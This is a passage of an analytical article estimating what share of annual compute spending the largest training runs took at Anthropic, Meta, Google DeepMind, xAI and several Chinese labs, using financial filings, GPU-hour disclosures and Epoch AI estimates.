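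A $400 million run in 2025 would have cost roughly ten times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is possible given what Anthropic told Mollick about future models, but there is no direct evidence for it. A run of more than $1.7 billion in 2026 is also possible, since development compute probably cost several times that in the first half of the year alone.

Because the bill is growing, any such share depends heavily on dates. A hypothetical $1 billion Anthropic run finished at the end of June 2026 would be 11 percent of the bill for that half-year, about 7 percent for the twelve months to June, and only 3 percent for calendar 2026. Knowing a run's cost but not its dates would therefore leave the share uncertain by more than a factor of three, even with exact accounts for every quarter.

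Another estimate uses the final-run share of development compute at developers with better evidence. Final runs took about 9 percent of development compute at OpenAI in 2024 and 18 percent for Olmo 3. Applying those percentages to Anthropic's $4.1 billion gives $370 million to $740 million for all of its final runs in 2025, or 5 to 11 percent of the compute bill. The largest run would take less, since Anthropic released several models that year. This range is only a rough guide, because Anthropic may well divide its compute differently.

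Anthropic has released figures on how it divides development compute for only one week, July 13 to 20, 2026. Safety work took about 6 percent and AI-driven research and development about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure isolates final runs, and the two categories may overlap. If two thirds of the third-quarter bill went to development and that week was typical, AI-driven work cost about $800 million in the quarter, or $3.2 billion a year. That annual figure is more than the $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion a run would need to cost in 2026 to match GPT-4.5's share. It is unclear how much of it pays for inference by the AI agents and how much for experiments they direct.

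The snapshot was part of a proposal that labs should measure and publish how they allocate compute. Anthropic argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also says it plans to embed outside evaluators with access to internal data to monitor metrics of this kind. They could probably work out what the largest run cost, whether or not Anthropic lets them publish it.

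## Google and Meta: Gemini and Llama 3 inside much larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that run huge numbers of AI chips for other purposes, and neither company publishes what its lab spends on compute. The parent companies' capital expenditure also pays for search, advertising and social feeds, and in Google's case for chips that it rents to cloud customers. The two labs' annual compute spending is therefore harder to estimate than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

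Meta published the number of GPU-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest released model of 2024. That run cost about 0.2 percent of the company's capital expenditure for the year. It used about 1 percent of the time on all of Meta's AI chips, and probably 1 to 5 percent of the time on the chips its AI lab used. For Google, both the cost of the runs and the lab's computing have to be estimated.

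### A run with a published size

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. In the model card, a short technical description published with it, Meta reports that training it took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. The two smaller models in the family took another 8.5 million. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the largest run cost $62 million to $93 million.

Meta's research paper allows a check on the GPU-hours. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the training budget was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and pre-training used up to 16,384 H100s. In the main configuration, each chip did about 400 trillion operations a second, a utilization of 41 percent. At that speed:

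GPU-hours = 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 26.4 million

The model card's total is 4.4 million GPU-hours higher. Interruptions and slower stages of training probably explain some of the gap, and post-training may explain the rest if the model card includes it. Utilization averaged about 35 percent over all 30.84 million GPU-hours, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. The run would have lasted 78 days if all 16,384 chips had been working throughout.

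Meta fixed the compute budget first and then chose the model's size using small training runs of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, which showed how the best size grows with the budget. Extrapolating to the full budget suggested 402 billion parameters. Even a hundred runs at the top of the range would have used less than 3 percent of the final run's FLOP. But Meta also trained small models to choose its mix of data and to judge individual datasets, so the total compute used for development remains unknown.

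### Dividing by Meta's spending or its chips

Meta (2025) reported capital expenditure of $39.23 billion for 2024. Training Llama 3.1 405B cost 0.16 to 0.24 percent of that, but capital expenditure far exceeds the cost of using the hardware for a year.

Depreciation comes closer, because it spreads the price of equipment over its life. Meta's depreciation and amortization came to $15.5 billion in 2024, and the run's rental cost equals 0.4 to 0.6 percent of that. But a comparison with depreciation should use the run's amortized cost instead of its rental cost. At the $1.15 an hour worked out earlier for an H100 bought a year before its run, training Llama 3.1 405B cost about $35 million, or 0.23 percent of depreciation and amortization.

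Depreciation also depends on accounting choices. In January 2025 Meta extended the assumed life of some servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. Depreciation and amortization in 2025 were $18.6 billion, according to Meta (2026). Without the change they would have been about $21.5 billion, so the new schedule raised any run's share by about 15 percent.

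Counting chip-hours avoids these problems. Suppose Meta had 350,000 H100s running for the whole of 2024:

- available chip-hours = 350,000 × 8,760 ≈ 3.07 billion
- share of the run = 30.84 million ÷ 3.07 billion ≈ 1.0 percent

Meta's real fleet was a mixture of chips and grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned 829,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, of which about 562,000 were running. The rest were in storage, in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service between about six weeks and six months after their sale. Meta was buying so fast that even a short delay left a large part of its stock idle.

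Dividing by the year-end figure would understate the run's share, because Meta had far fewer chips when it trained the model. For a fleet that grows by a constant percentage, the average over a year is:

average = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

Epoch AI's figures imply that Meta's operating fleet tripled in 2025. If it also tripled in 2024, it began 2024 at about 187,000 H100-equivalents and averaged 341,000 over the year. The run's share is then 1.0 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if calculated from the year-end fleet. So 350,000 is a reasonable figure for the 2024 average, although much too low for the end of that year.

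### The part that belonged to the AI lab

Meta uses much of its computing for purposes other than Llama. Its recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are also large AI models, and they support a business that had more than $160 billion of advertising revenue in 2024. A comparison with OpenAI should exclude the computing used for these systems.

In its AI Chip Users estimates, Epoch AI starts with the chips Meta owns, removes those not yet running, and multiplies the remainder by the share it thinks the AI lab used. It puts that share at 45 percent for the end of 2024, with a 90 percent range of 25 to 81 percent. The resulting estimate for the lab is 248,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 124,000 to 480,000.

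The best evidence for the share is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built in late 2024 and said it would use for its most advanced models. Epoch AI guesses that Meta did not share the cluster with its recommender teams. If so, the lab had at least 100,000 H100s, and a share below 20 percent is unlikely. The upper end of the range has less support. Epoch AI calls its similar estimate for 2025 "pretty rough" and doesn't claim better evidence for 2024.

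If the lab's chips also tripled in number over the year, they averaged about 150,000 H100-equivalents and supplied 1.32 billion chip-hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B used 2.3 percent of those hours, or between 1.2 and 4.7 percent across Epoch AI's range. Renting the lab's computing for the year at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $2.6 billion, which is less than half of OpenAI's computing bill and 7 percent of Meta's capital expenditure.

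The training data ended in December 2023 and Meta released the model in July 2024, so most of the run probably took place in the first half of 2024. Under the same growth assumption, the lab averaged only 87,000 H100-equivalents over the twelve months to the end of June. The run's share of chip-hours over that period rises again, to about 4 percent.

| What the run is divided by | Size | Share of Llama 3.1 405B |
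|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, 2024 | $39.23 billion | 0.16–0.24% |
| Depreciation and amortization, 2024 | $15.5 billion | 0.4–0.6% |
| All of Meta's operating AI chips, 2024 average | 341,000 H100-equivalents | 1.0% |
| The AI lab's chips, 2024 average | 150,000 H100-equivalents | 2.3% |
| The AI lab's chips, twelve months to June 2024 | 87,000 H100-equivalents | 4.1% |

The largest share in the table is about 25 times the smallest, although the number of GPU-hours is the same in every row. The 2.3 percent figure is the most comparable with the other labs' calendar-year shares.

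Llama 3.1 405B's share is much lower than that of GPT-4.5, which took almost 10 percent of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024. Most of the difference comes from the size of the runs. On the central estimate, GPT-4.5 used 184 million GPU-hours, six times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, while OpenAI's average fleet was only about 1.4 times as large as the estimated fleet of Meta's lab.

The three Llama 3.1 training runs took 39.3 million GPU-hours, or 3 percent of the lab's estimated total. Nobody outside Meta knows how much of that total went to development. If it was about three quarters, as at OpenAI in 2024, the three runs used 4 percent of development compute. Meta also released other models that year, so all its final training runs together would have used at least 4 percent.

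### Behemoth and Muse Wonder

Meta's next big run, Llama 4 Behemoth, did not lead to a release. According to Epoch AI, it was the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 and used 32,000 H100s. Like OpenAI's unsuccessful Orion run, it doesn't count as a final run, but it is useful evidence of how much a lab will commit to one model.

The cost of training Behemoth depends on the length of the run as well as the number of chips. If it trained for 78 days, the minimum length of the Llama 3.1 405B run, it used about 60 million GPU-hours, worth $120 million to $180 million. If it trained for 122 days, the central estimate for GPT-4.5, it used 94 million GPU-hours, worth $190 million to $280 million.

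The share depends even more on the year in which the run took place. Epoch AI estimates that the lab's stock of chips grew from 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 996,000 a year later, which implies an average of about 540,000 for 2025. A run of 60 million to 94 million GPU-hours would be 1.3 to 2.0 percent of the lab's computing in 2025, but 4.6 to 7.1 percent of its computing in 2024. If the run spanned both years, each year's share would be lower because only part of the run would count toward it.

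Meta had enough chips for a much larger training run. Running all 100,000 H100s in its new cluster for 122 days would have taken 293 million GPU-hours, or about 6 percent of the lab's computing in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Meta never used the whole cluster for one full training run.

How Meta divided its chips in 2025 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 52 percent, with a range of 33 to 81 percent. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 said recommendation systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of that year's new computing capacity to the lab. These estimates agree fairly well, but none comes from Meta.

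Meta said in January 2025 that its core business would receive most of that year's capital expenditure. Epoch AI explains that the AI lab could still have received most of the new AI chips, because capital expenditure also covers ordinary infrastructure. Suppose 70 percent of capital expenditure goes to AI and 30 percent to ordinary infrastructure for the core business. Recommender systems then need only another 21 percent for the core business to reach 51 percent. They would account for 30 percent of the AI spending, leaving 70 percent for the lab. Meta also made the statement before its expensive hiring campaign for the AI lab, now called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

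Since then, capital expenditure has become an even worse denominator. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's capital expenditure rose to $72.2 billion in 2025 and that the company expected $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. GPT-4.5 accounted for 5.7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending. To account for the same share of $140 billion, a training run would have to cost about $8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

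Meta's capital expenditure leaves out a growing part of the computing power its AI lab uses, because renting chips is an operating expense. From late 2025, Meta signed large contracts to rent chips from cloud companies, including Google and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Meta was renting about 91,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though it allows a one in four chance that none of the new capacity was available yet. For simplicity, it assigns all of the rented chips to the lab.

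In October 2026, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Gerut describes as the lab's first frontier model. No training cost is available, but we can estimate what the run would have had to cost to reach 5.7 percent of the lab's annual compute spending. At $2 an hour, the lab's 996,000 H100-equivalents would rent for $17.5 billion a year, and 5.7 percent of that is $1.0 billion. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips gives $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion. These figures are probably too low for calendar 2026, because Meta kept adding chips during the year.

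### Why Gemini Ultra has two very different costs

Gemini Ultra was the largest model in Google's first Gemini family and a competitor to GPT-4. The 2024 AI Index estimated its training cost at $191 million, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. The next year's edition gave $192 million, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*. Both are outside estimates based on cloud rental prices.

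Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortized cost of $30 million for Gemini Ultra. Rental estimates are usually about twice the amortized cost, but here they are more than six times as high. Gemini Ultra cost about 2.4 times as much as GPT-4 at rental prices, but a quarter less on the amortized measure.

The reason is probably the hardware. Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs, chips that it designs for AI and rents out but does not sell. Cottier and colleagues therefore had no purchase price to start from. They made two estimates of what a TPU was worth:

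- The low estimate is the cost of manufacturing, scaled from the parts in an Nvidia H100. For a TPU v4, it is $2,203.
- The high estimate is what a similar GPU would sell for, which includes Nvidia's profit. For a TPU v4, it is $12,119.

They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. If Gemini Ultra ran on TPU v4s, the low price would reduce the $30 million estimate to roughly $13 million, and the high price would raise it to roughly $70 million. These figures assume the whole cost is proportional to the chip price, which is nearly true in their method because they calculate server and network costs as multiples of that price. Even $70 million is well below $191 million, so uncertainty about the value of a TPU explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest may be the markup in Google's cloud prices.

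For Google itself, the amortized figure is probably closer to what the run cost.

Google doesn't publish its total compute spending, so these costs can't be compared with it directly. The nearest public figure is "Alphabet-level activities", an expense line in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet says the line mainly covers shared AI research and development, but it also includes philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. According to Epoch AI, it was $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025.

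If half of the 2023 amount, or $4.6 billion, went to computing, Gemini Ultra's amortized cost was 0.7 percent of that computing budget. The rental estimate would be 4.2 percent, but this is too high because it compares a customer's price with Google's own costs. The one-half share is a guess. AI probably made up less of the line in 2023 than it does now, and a smaller computing budget would raise both percentages. The line also excludes most of the computing that serves users, so these percentages are closer to shares of development compute than of total compute spending.

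### How many chips Google DeepMind uses

Google probably owns more AI computing than any other company, but DeepMind's part of it is unclear. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 has three steps:

- Google owned about 5.0 million H100-equivalents, three quarters of them TPUs.
- About 69 percent of those were running, or 3.4 million.
- DeepMind and its models used 46 percent of the running chips, or 1.58 million.

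The last step is the most uncertain. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing went to Google Cloud in 2025. But the cloud half includes some DeepMind work, because businesses buy access to Gemini through Google Cloud. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and consumer products such as the Gemini chatbot, along with advertising, maps, translation and much else. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately:

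DeepMind's share = (0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

A comparison with Gemini's competitors gives the 35 percent figure some support. Google's cloud business ran on about 2 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks that businesses buy less of Gemini than of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Since Anthropic probably used fewer than 1 million H100-equivalents to serve all its customers, Gemini's business customers are unlikely to have needed more than that.

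Epoch AI relies more on judgment for the internal half. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research took about 40 percent of Google's computing. If that is right, and half of the total went to the cloud business, only 10 percent was left for consumer Gemini, advertising and every other internal use. That seems very little for a company with an advertising business as large as Meta's. Either the SemiAnalysis figure is too high or the two sources define computing differently. Google has not said whether its even split refers to chips, power or money.

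Combining all these uncertainties gives a range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind. The low end is below Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million, and the high end is well above OpenAI's 1.74 million.

### What a Gemini run would have to cost

At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, the chips DeepMind had at the end of 2025 would cost $17.5 billion to $44 billion a year to rent. The table shows how large a training run would have to be to match GPT-4.5's 5.7 percent share. The last column shows the share that a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's pre-training would take, assuming it used 250,000 H100-equivalents for 122 days.

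| DeepMind's chips at the end of 2025 | Rental value of a year's use | Cost of a run with a 5.7% share | Share of an Astra-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million H100-equivalents | $17.5 billion | $1.0 billion | 8.4% |
| 1.58 million | $27.7 billion | $1.6 billion | 5.3% |
| 2.5 million | $43.8 billion | $2.5 billion | 3.3% |

These denominators are for a year in which the fleet stays at its December 2025 size. They are therefore too low for 2026, which makes the shares in the last column too high. For 2025, the denominators are too high. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so if the fleet grew steadily, it averaged about 880,000 in 2025. Renting that much computing for the year would have cost $15.4 billion, close to OpenAI's $16 billion bill, and a run with a 5.7 percent share would have cost about $880 million.

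As with Anthropic's models, the share depends heavily on when the run took place. A $1 billion run would be 6.5 percent of DeepMind's computing in 2025 but 3.6 percent of a year's use of the December fleet. Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 could therefore have cost much more than its predecessor and still taken a smaller share.

Google's own costs are lower than these rental values. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Google's TPU v7 costs 44 percent less per chip-hour than a comparable Nvidia system, and Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit. Epoch AI therefore thinks DeepMind's compute may cost less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour. A run worth $1.6 billion at rental prices might cost Google less than $800 million. The run's share of annual compute spending would not change, as long as both were calculated at the same price per hour.

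Alphabet's accounts suggest that DeepMind may have had more chips than the central estimate. If half of the $16.8 billion for Alphabet-level activities in 2025 paid for computing at $1 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would cover about 960,000 of them running all year. This is more than the average of 880,000 for all of DeepMind's uses, even though the expense line mostly covers research and excludes the computing that serves Gemini's users. Epoch AI suspects that the figure is too high and gives the accounts little weight, since salaries and data may take more than half of the money. If the figure is right, though, DeepMind's fleet was nearer the upper end of the range, and any given Gemini run took a smaller share of it.

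## xAI: Grok and the Colossus data centers

xAI built one of the world's largest AI clusters before it had many customers, so it could have put an unusually large part of its computing into a single run. Elon Musk founded the lab in 2023 to develop the Grok models. Its largest run with a cost estimate is Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI thinks cost $490 million.

That run took roughly 8 to 10 percent of xAI's chip time in 2025, about the same share as GPT-4.5 took of OpenAI's in 2024. xAI's share looks higher when measured over the twelve months before the release, and much lower when the run's cost is divided by xAI's spending on data center construction. So xAI was at most a mild exception.

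xAI's accounts are public because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the lab in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares on the stock market. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combines xAI with the social network X in one "AI segment" and restates earlier years' results on the same basis.

### How large Colossus was

xAI trains Grok mainly in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It brought the first cluster of its Colossus data center online in 122 days by reusing the shell of an old factory. Musk put the cluster at 100,000 H100s when it started up in 2024. During 2025, Colossus grew to more than 200,000 GPUs of three types, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*.

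Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an analysis of the share offering, assumes that Colossus now has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a Blackwell chip such as the GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast. That makes 275,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 300,000.

A second group of data centers, Colossus 2, extends across the state line into Mississippi. The two sites together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI was using 615,000 across all its sites, including smaller ones, about a third as many as OpenAI. xAI aimed to expand Colossus 2 alone to about 1.4 million.

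### What Grok 4 cost

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, eight times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch based the estimate on what was known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. xAI has not published the length of the run, but 246 million H100-hours would take 51 days on 200,000 H100s or 103 days on 100,000.

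The number of operations is less certain. At 30 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, that much chip time comes to about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-4.5's estimated 2 × 10^26. The total could be nearly double if xAI used 8-bit precision for most of the training, since H100s run twice as fast that way.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run in two ways. The first multiplies the H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The second estimates how much value the purchased chips lost during the run and adds the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both give $490 million. The figure covers the hardware and power used to train the model and excludes researchers' pay and preparatory experiments.

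The two methods rarely agree this closely, and they may do so here partly because xAI's chips were new. Under Cottier and colleagues' method, a new H100 that costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, loses about $1.47 of value an hour. With about 13 cents added for electricity, Grok 4 would have cost around $400 million.

Both methods use the same 246 million hours of chip time, so their agreement doesn't confirm the cost. Epoch AI cautions that this number depends largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Going from the lowest to the highest rental price changes the result by only about 15 percent, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the chip time.

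### The reinforcement learning half

xAI spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a news summary that calls this a first for the industry. An estimate for Grok 4 that left out reinforcement learning would therefore miss half of the run, whereas the same omission hardly matters for GPT-4, which had very little post-training.

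"Equal compute" could mean equal chip time or equal FLOP. If it means chip time, each half took 123 million H100-hours and cost about $245 million. If it means FLOP, reinforcement learning probably cost more than pre-training, because it uses chips less efficiently. For example, if pre-training took 123 million hours at 30 percent utilization, the same number of operations at 10 percent utilization would take reinforcement learning 369 million hours, and the whole run would cost about $1 billion. Colossus was large enough for this, since 200,000 chips would finish the reinforcement learning in 77 days.

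xAI also may not have pre-trained a new model for Grok 4. It could have started from the model it pre-trained for Grok 3 and put the new compute into reinforcement learning. The estimates for OpenAI's o-series count only the training added to an existing model. If Grok 4 was built the same way, the equivalent figure is about $245 million, and the other half of the $490 million belongs to Grok 3.

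### Dividing by the accounts

SpaceX reports that its AI segment had total costs of $4.2 billion in 2024 and $9.6 billion in 2025. Research and development costs grew fastest, from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion. The segment's capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in 2025. The cost of training Grok 4 is equal to 5.1 percent of the segment's total costs for 2025 and 3.9 percent of its capital expenditure that year.

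Neither percentage is a good estimate of the largest-run share. The operating costs include X's staff, payments to people who post on X, and $487 million of restructuring charges, mostly from Musk's takeover of Twitter. The AI lab's compute costs have to be estimated from the reasons SpaceX gives for each change:

- Development: research and development costs rose by $3.9 billion in 2025, of which $3.1 billion was for GPU depreciation, infrastructure and cloud computing. Adding the $321 million by which hardware depreciation had risen in 2024 gives at least $3.4 billion. The rest of the 2025 increase, $775 million, was for pay and overhead, so development compute was at most $4.3 billion.
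- Serving customers: infrastructure and cloud costs rose by $412 million as subscriptions to X and Grok grew. This is a rough figure for Grok's inference, since xAI had hardly any revenue from Grok before 2025.

The total is $3.8 billion to $4.7 billion. It leaves out most of the older computing that runs the social network X, just as the estimates for Meta's lab leave out Meta's recommender systems.

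| Divided by (2025) | Size | Grok 4's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI segment's capital expenditure | $12.7 billion | 3.9% |
| AI segment's operating costs, including X | $9.6 billion | 5.1% |
| AI segment's research and development | $5.1 billion | 9.7% |
| Estimated compute costs | $3.8 billion to $4.7 billion | 10–13% |
| Estimated chip time | 2.5 billion to 3.2 billion H100-hours | 8–10% |

The training run's share of xAI's compute costs is about three times its share of capital expenditure. This is partly because capital expenditure pays for several years of use at once, and partly because xAI was expanding quickly, with much of the money going into Colossus 2, which will train later models.

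The newsletter The Innovation Attorney puts the AI segment's 2025 free cash flow loss at $14 billion. Dividing by that loss would give 3.5 percent, but the loss has the same problem as capital expenditure and also depends on how much advertising X sold.

The last row of the table is the best guide because it doesn't depend on prices. It assumes that xAI began 2025 with 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents and grew steadily to 615,000, for an average of 284,000 to 369,000. Spreading the estimated compute costs over those chips gives $1.20 to $1.90 an hour, less than the $2 that Epoch AI's estimate implies for Grok 4. The run takes a larger share of the money than of the chip time because the 10 to 13 percent figure compares a run at market prices with a bill at xAI's own costs.

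### Whether xAI was an exception

Grok 4's share of 8 to 10 percent is similar to that of GPT-4.5, which took almost 10 percent of OpenAI's chip time in 2024. Grok 4's share is lower than it would otherwise be because the calendar year includes six months of rapid growth after the run ended. AI research and development cost $908 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $4.2 billion in the remaining three quarters combined.

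Grok 4's share is higher over the twelve months to the end of June 2025. If Colossus had 100,000 H100s for the last four months of 2024 and 200,000 for the first half of 2025, it supplied about 1.16 billion H100-hours, and Grok 4 took 21 percent of them. xAI also rented some computing from Oracle in 2024, and including it would lower Grok 4's share a little. By comparison, GPT-4.5 took about 14 percent of OpenAI's capacity over the twelve months to the end of its run.

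So xAI may have devoted about one and a half times as large a share of its available computing to one model as OpenAI did. This depends on counting Grok 4's pre-training and reinforcement learning as a single run. If the pre-training belongs to Grok 3, each part took about 11 percent, less than GPT-4.5's share. If reinforcement learning matched pre-training in FLOP and took 369 million hours, the whole run took more than 40 percent of the available chip time, and xAI was a real exception. There isn't enough evidence to rule out either alternative, though Epoch AI's estimate of the chip time supports the original figure of about one and a half times OpenAI's share.

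The accounts for 2024 also suggest a fairly large share. If pre-training Grok 3 cost $245 million and all took place that year, it used about a fifth of the $1.2 billion that the AI segment spent on research and development. Its share of compute spending alone would be larger, because the $1.2 billion includes salaries. But xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so some of the pre-training may have taken place in January 2025.

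xAI had few customers, which left more of its computing for development. Serving them took about a tenth of its estimated compute costs in 2025, compared with about a quarter at OpenAI in 2024. Yet Grok 4 took only about 8 to 11 percent of the chip time left for development, while GPT-4.5 took about 13 percent, assuming OpenAI divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending. xAI's spare capacity seems to have gone into experiments and later models, or sat idle. The Innovation Attorney notes that SpaceX doesn't disclose how heavily it uses its data centers.

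### Renting out Colossus in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment spent $2.4 billion on research and development and $7.7 billion on capital expenditure. This was the last quarter in which the accounts mostly reflected a company building AI for its own use. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic until May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, with a lower price for the first two months. Epoch AI reports that the deal covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

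SpaceX also rents 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year, according to Robonomics. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, compared with a little over $5 for Anthropic. Google pays more partly because the chips it rents are probably all from the newer Blackwell generation, while most of Anthropic's are older.

The rented chips can be converted to H100-equivalents:

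- Anthropic: 275,000 from Colossus 1, plus 95,000 Blackwell chips from Colossus 2, makes about 510,000.
- Google: 110,000 Blackwell chips make about 275,000.

Together that is nearly 790,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI's fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX can supply them and still train Grok only because Colossus 2 is growing. If that site reaches its target of 1.4 million and Colossus 1 stays at 300,000, SpaceX will have 1.7 million, with about 910,000 left for its own models and any other customers.

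The largest-run share should exclude the rented chips, because they do no work on Grok. Anthropic's compute bill already includes the ones it uses, and counting them for xAI as well would put the same chips in two labs' denominators. The effect is large. Suppose xAI trains a model on 250,000 H100-equivalents for 122 days, the scale assumed for the pre-training of GPT-6 Astra:

- share of all SpaceX's AI chips = (250,000 × 122) ÷ (1.7 million × 365) ≈ 4.9 percent
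- share of the chips it keeps = (250,000 × 122) ÷ (910,000 × 365) ≈ 9.2 percent

In dollars, the correct adjustment is to subtract what SpaceX spends on the chips it rents out, not the rent it receives. The two contracts bring in about $26 billion a year, but the AI segment's first-quarter costs were only $13 billion annualized, so subtracting the rent from costs at that level would leave a negative amount for Grok. At xAI's estimated 2025 cost of $1.20 to $1.90 per H100-equivalent hour, the rented chips cost $8 billion to $13 billion a year.

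This makes the newer accounts harder to use. At full price, the two contracts are worth about $6.5 billion a quarter, eight times the AI segment's revenue in the first quarter. In October 2026 SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to the AI business. Rent from other labs is the most likely explanation, so the profit is little help in estimating what SpaceX spends on Grok.

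Successors to Grok 4 have no published training costs. xAI trained Grok 4.5 on hundreds of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, mostly in software engineering, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5*. xAI's system let long attempts at a task continue while training went on in parallel, which should reduce the time chips spend waiting. Estimates for this run should therefore not assume the very low utilization of older systems.

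SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in June 2026 and expects its next models to grow toward several trillion parameters. If Grok 5's training run were as large as Astra's, it would use about 730 million H100-hours, three times as many as Grok 4. That would be 9.2 percent of a year's computing on the chips that SpaceX keeps, about the same share as Grok 4 took.

Some of the capacity is hard to classify. SpaceX also provides computing to Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and the two are working together to improve Grok. SpaceX says the agreement may add to its research and development costs. Only the chips that Cursor uses to improve Grok belong in xAI's development compute, not those that serve Cursor's customers. The capacity contracted to Anthropic could also change, because after the first three months either company can end the contract early with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could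 then use those chips for a much larger run of its own.

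## MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek: smaller labs with fuller disclosure

Three Chinese labs have published figures that most larger labs keep private. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents show what they spent on computing for development. DeepSeek does not publish financial accounts, but it has disclosed how many GPU-hours went into its V3 model.

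MiniMax's largest run, for a video model, probably took 8 to 10 percent of its compute spending. Z.ai's took roughly 3.5 to 5 percent. DeepSeek-V3's share could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 15 percent, because nobody outside the company knows how many chips it had.

### The three-company comparison

Denain and Wu used listing documents from MiniMax and Z.ai to test whether OpenAI's low final-run share of development compute in 2024 was a fluke. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes language, video, speech and music models. Z.ai, based in Beijing and formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM language models. Both are far smaller than OpenAI, and they sell different products.

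With a lag of one quarter between spending and release, MiniMax's spending window runs from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai's from July 2024 to June 2025. Denain and Wu priced the runs as if they ran on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips, so they assumed somewhat lower utilization than usual. Their 50,000 draws also varied a model's FLOP if the lab had said too little about it. They counted a base model only once, even if the lab also released a fine-tuned version.

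| | MiniMax | Z.ai | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development compute | $141 million | $216 million | $5 billion |
| Final-run share of development compute | 22.6% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Implied cost of all final runs | $32 million | $27 million | $480 million |

Final runs were a minority everywhere, although OpenAI spent 23 times as much on development as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax.

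The two Chinese labs' shares could be too low if the labs used a lot of reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give two utilization ranges for that stage, one centered on about 10 percent and the other on about 3 percent. The same operations cost three times as much at the lower utilization. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of a lab's final-run FLOP, switching from the higher range to the lower one would raise the total cost of its final runs by about 44 percent. Z.ai's share would rise from 12 percent to almost 18 percent.

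### Bills that don't add up

The denominators also have a problem. According to Epoch AI's separate figures for shorter periods, again from the listing documents, MiniMax spent $142 million on development compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first six.

MiniMax's two sets of figures can't both be right, because one gives a cost of $142 million for nine months and the other gives $141 million for all twelve. MiniMax reported research and development expenses of $138.7 million for the first nine months of 2024 and $189.0 million for the full year, which leaves $50.3 million for the last quarter.

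The nine-month figure looks sound. It is 79 percent of the $180.3 million that MiniMax recorded as research and development over those months. That leaves $38 million to cover researchers' pay, and the whole company's staff cost $48 million. If compute was also 79 percent of the $50.3 million in research and development recorded for late 2024, MiniMax spent about $182 million on compute over the twelve months. The final runs would then be 17 or 18 percent of compute spending instead of 22.6 percent.

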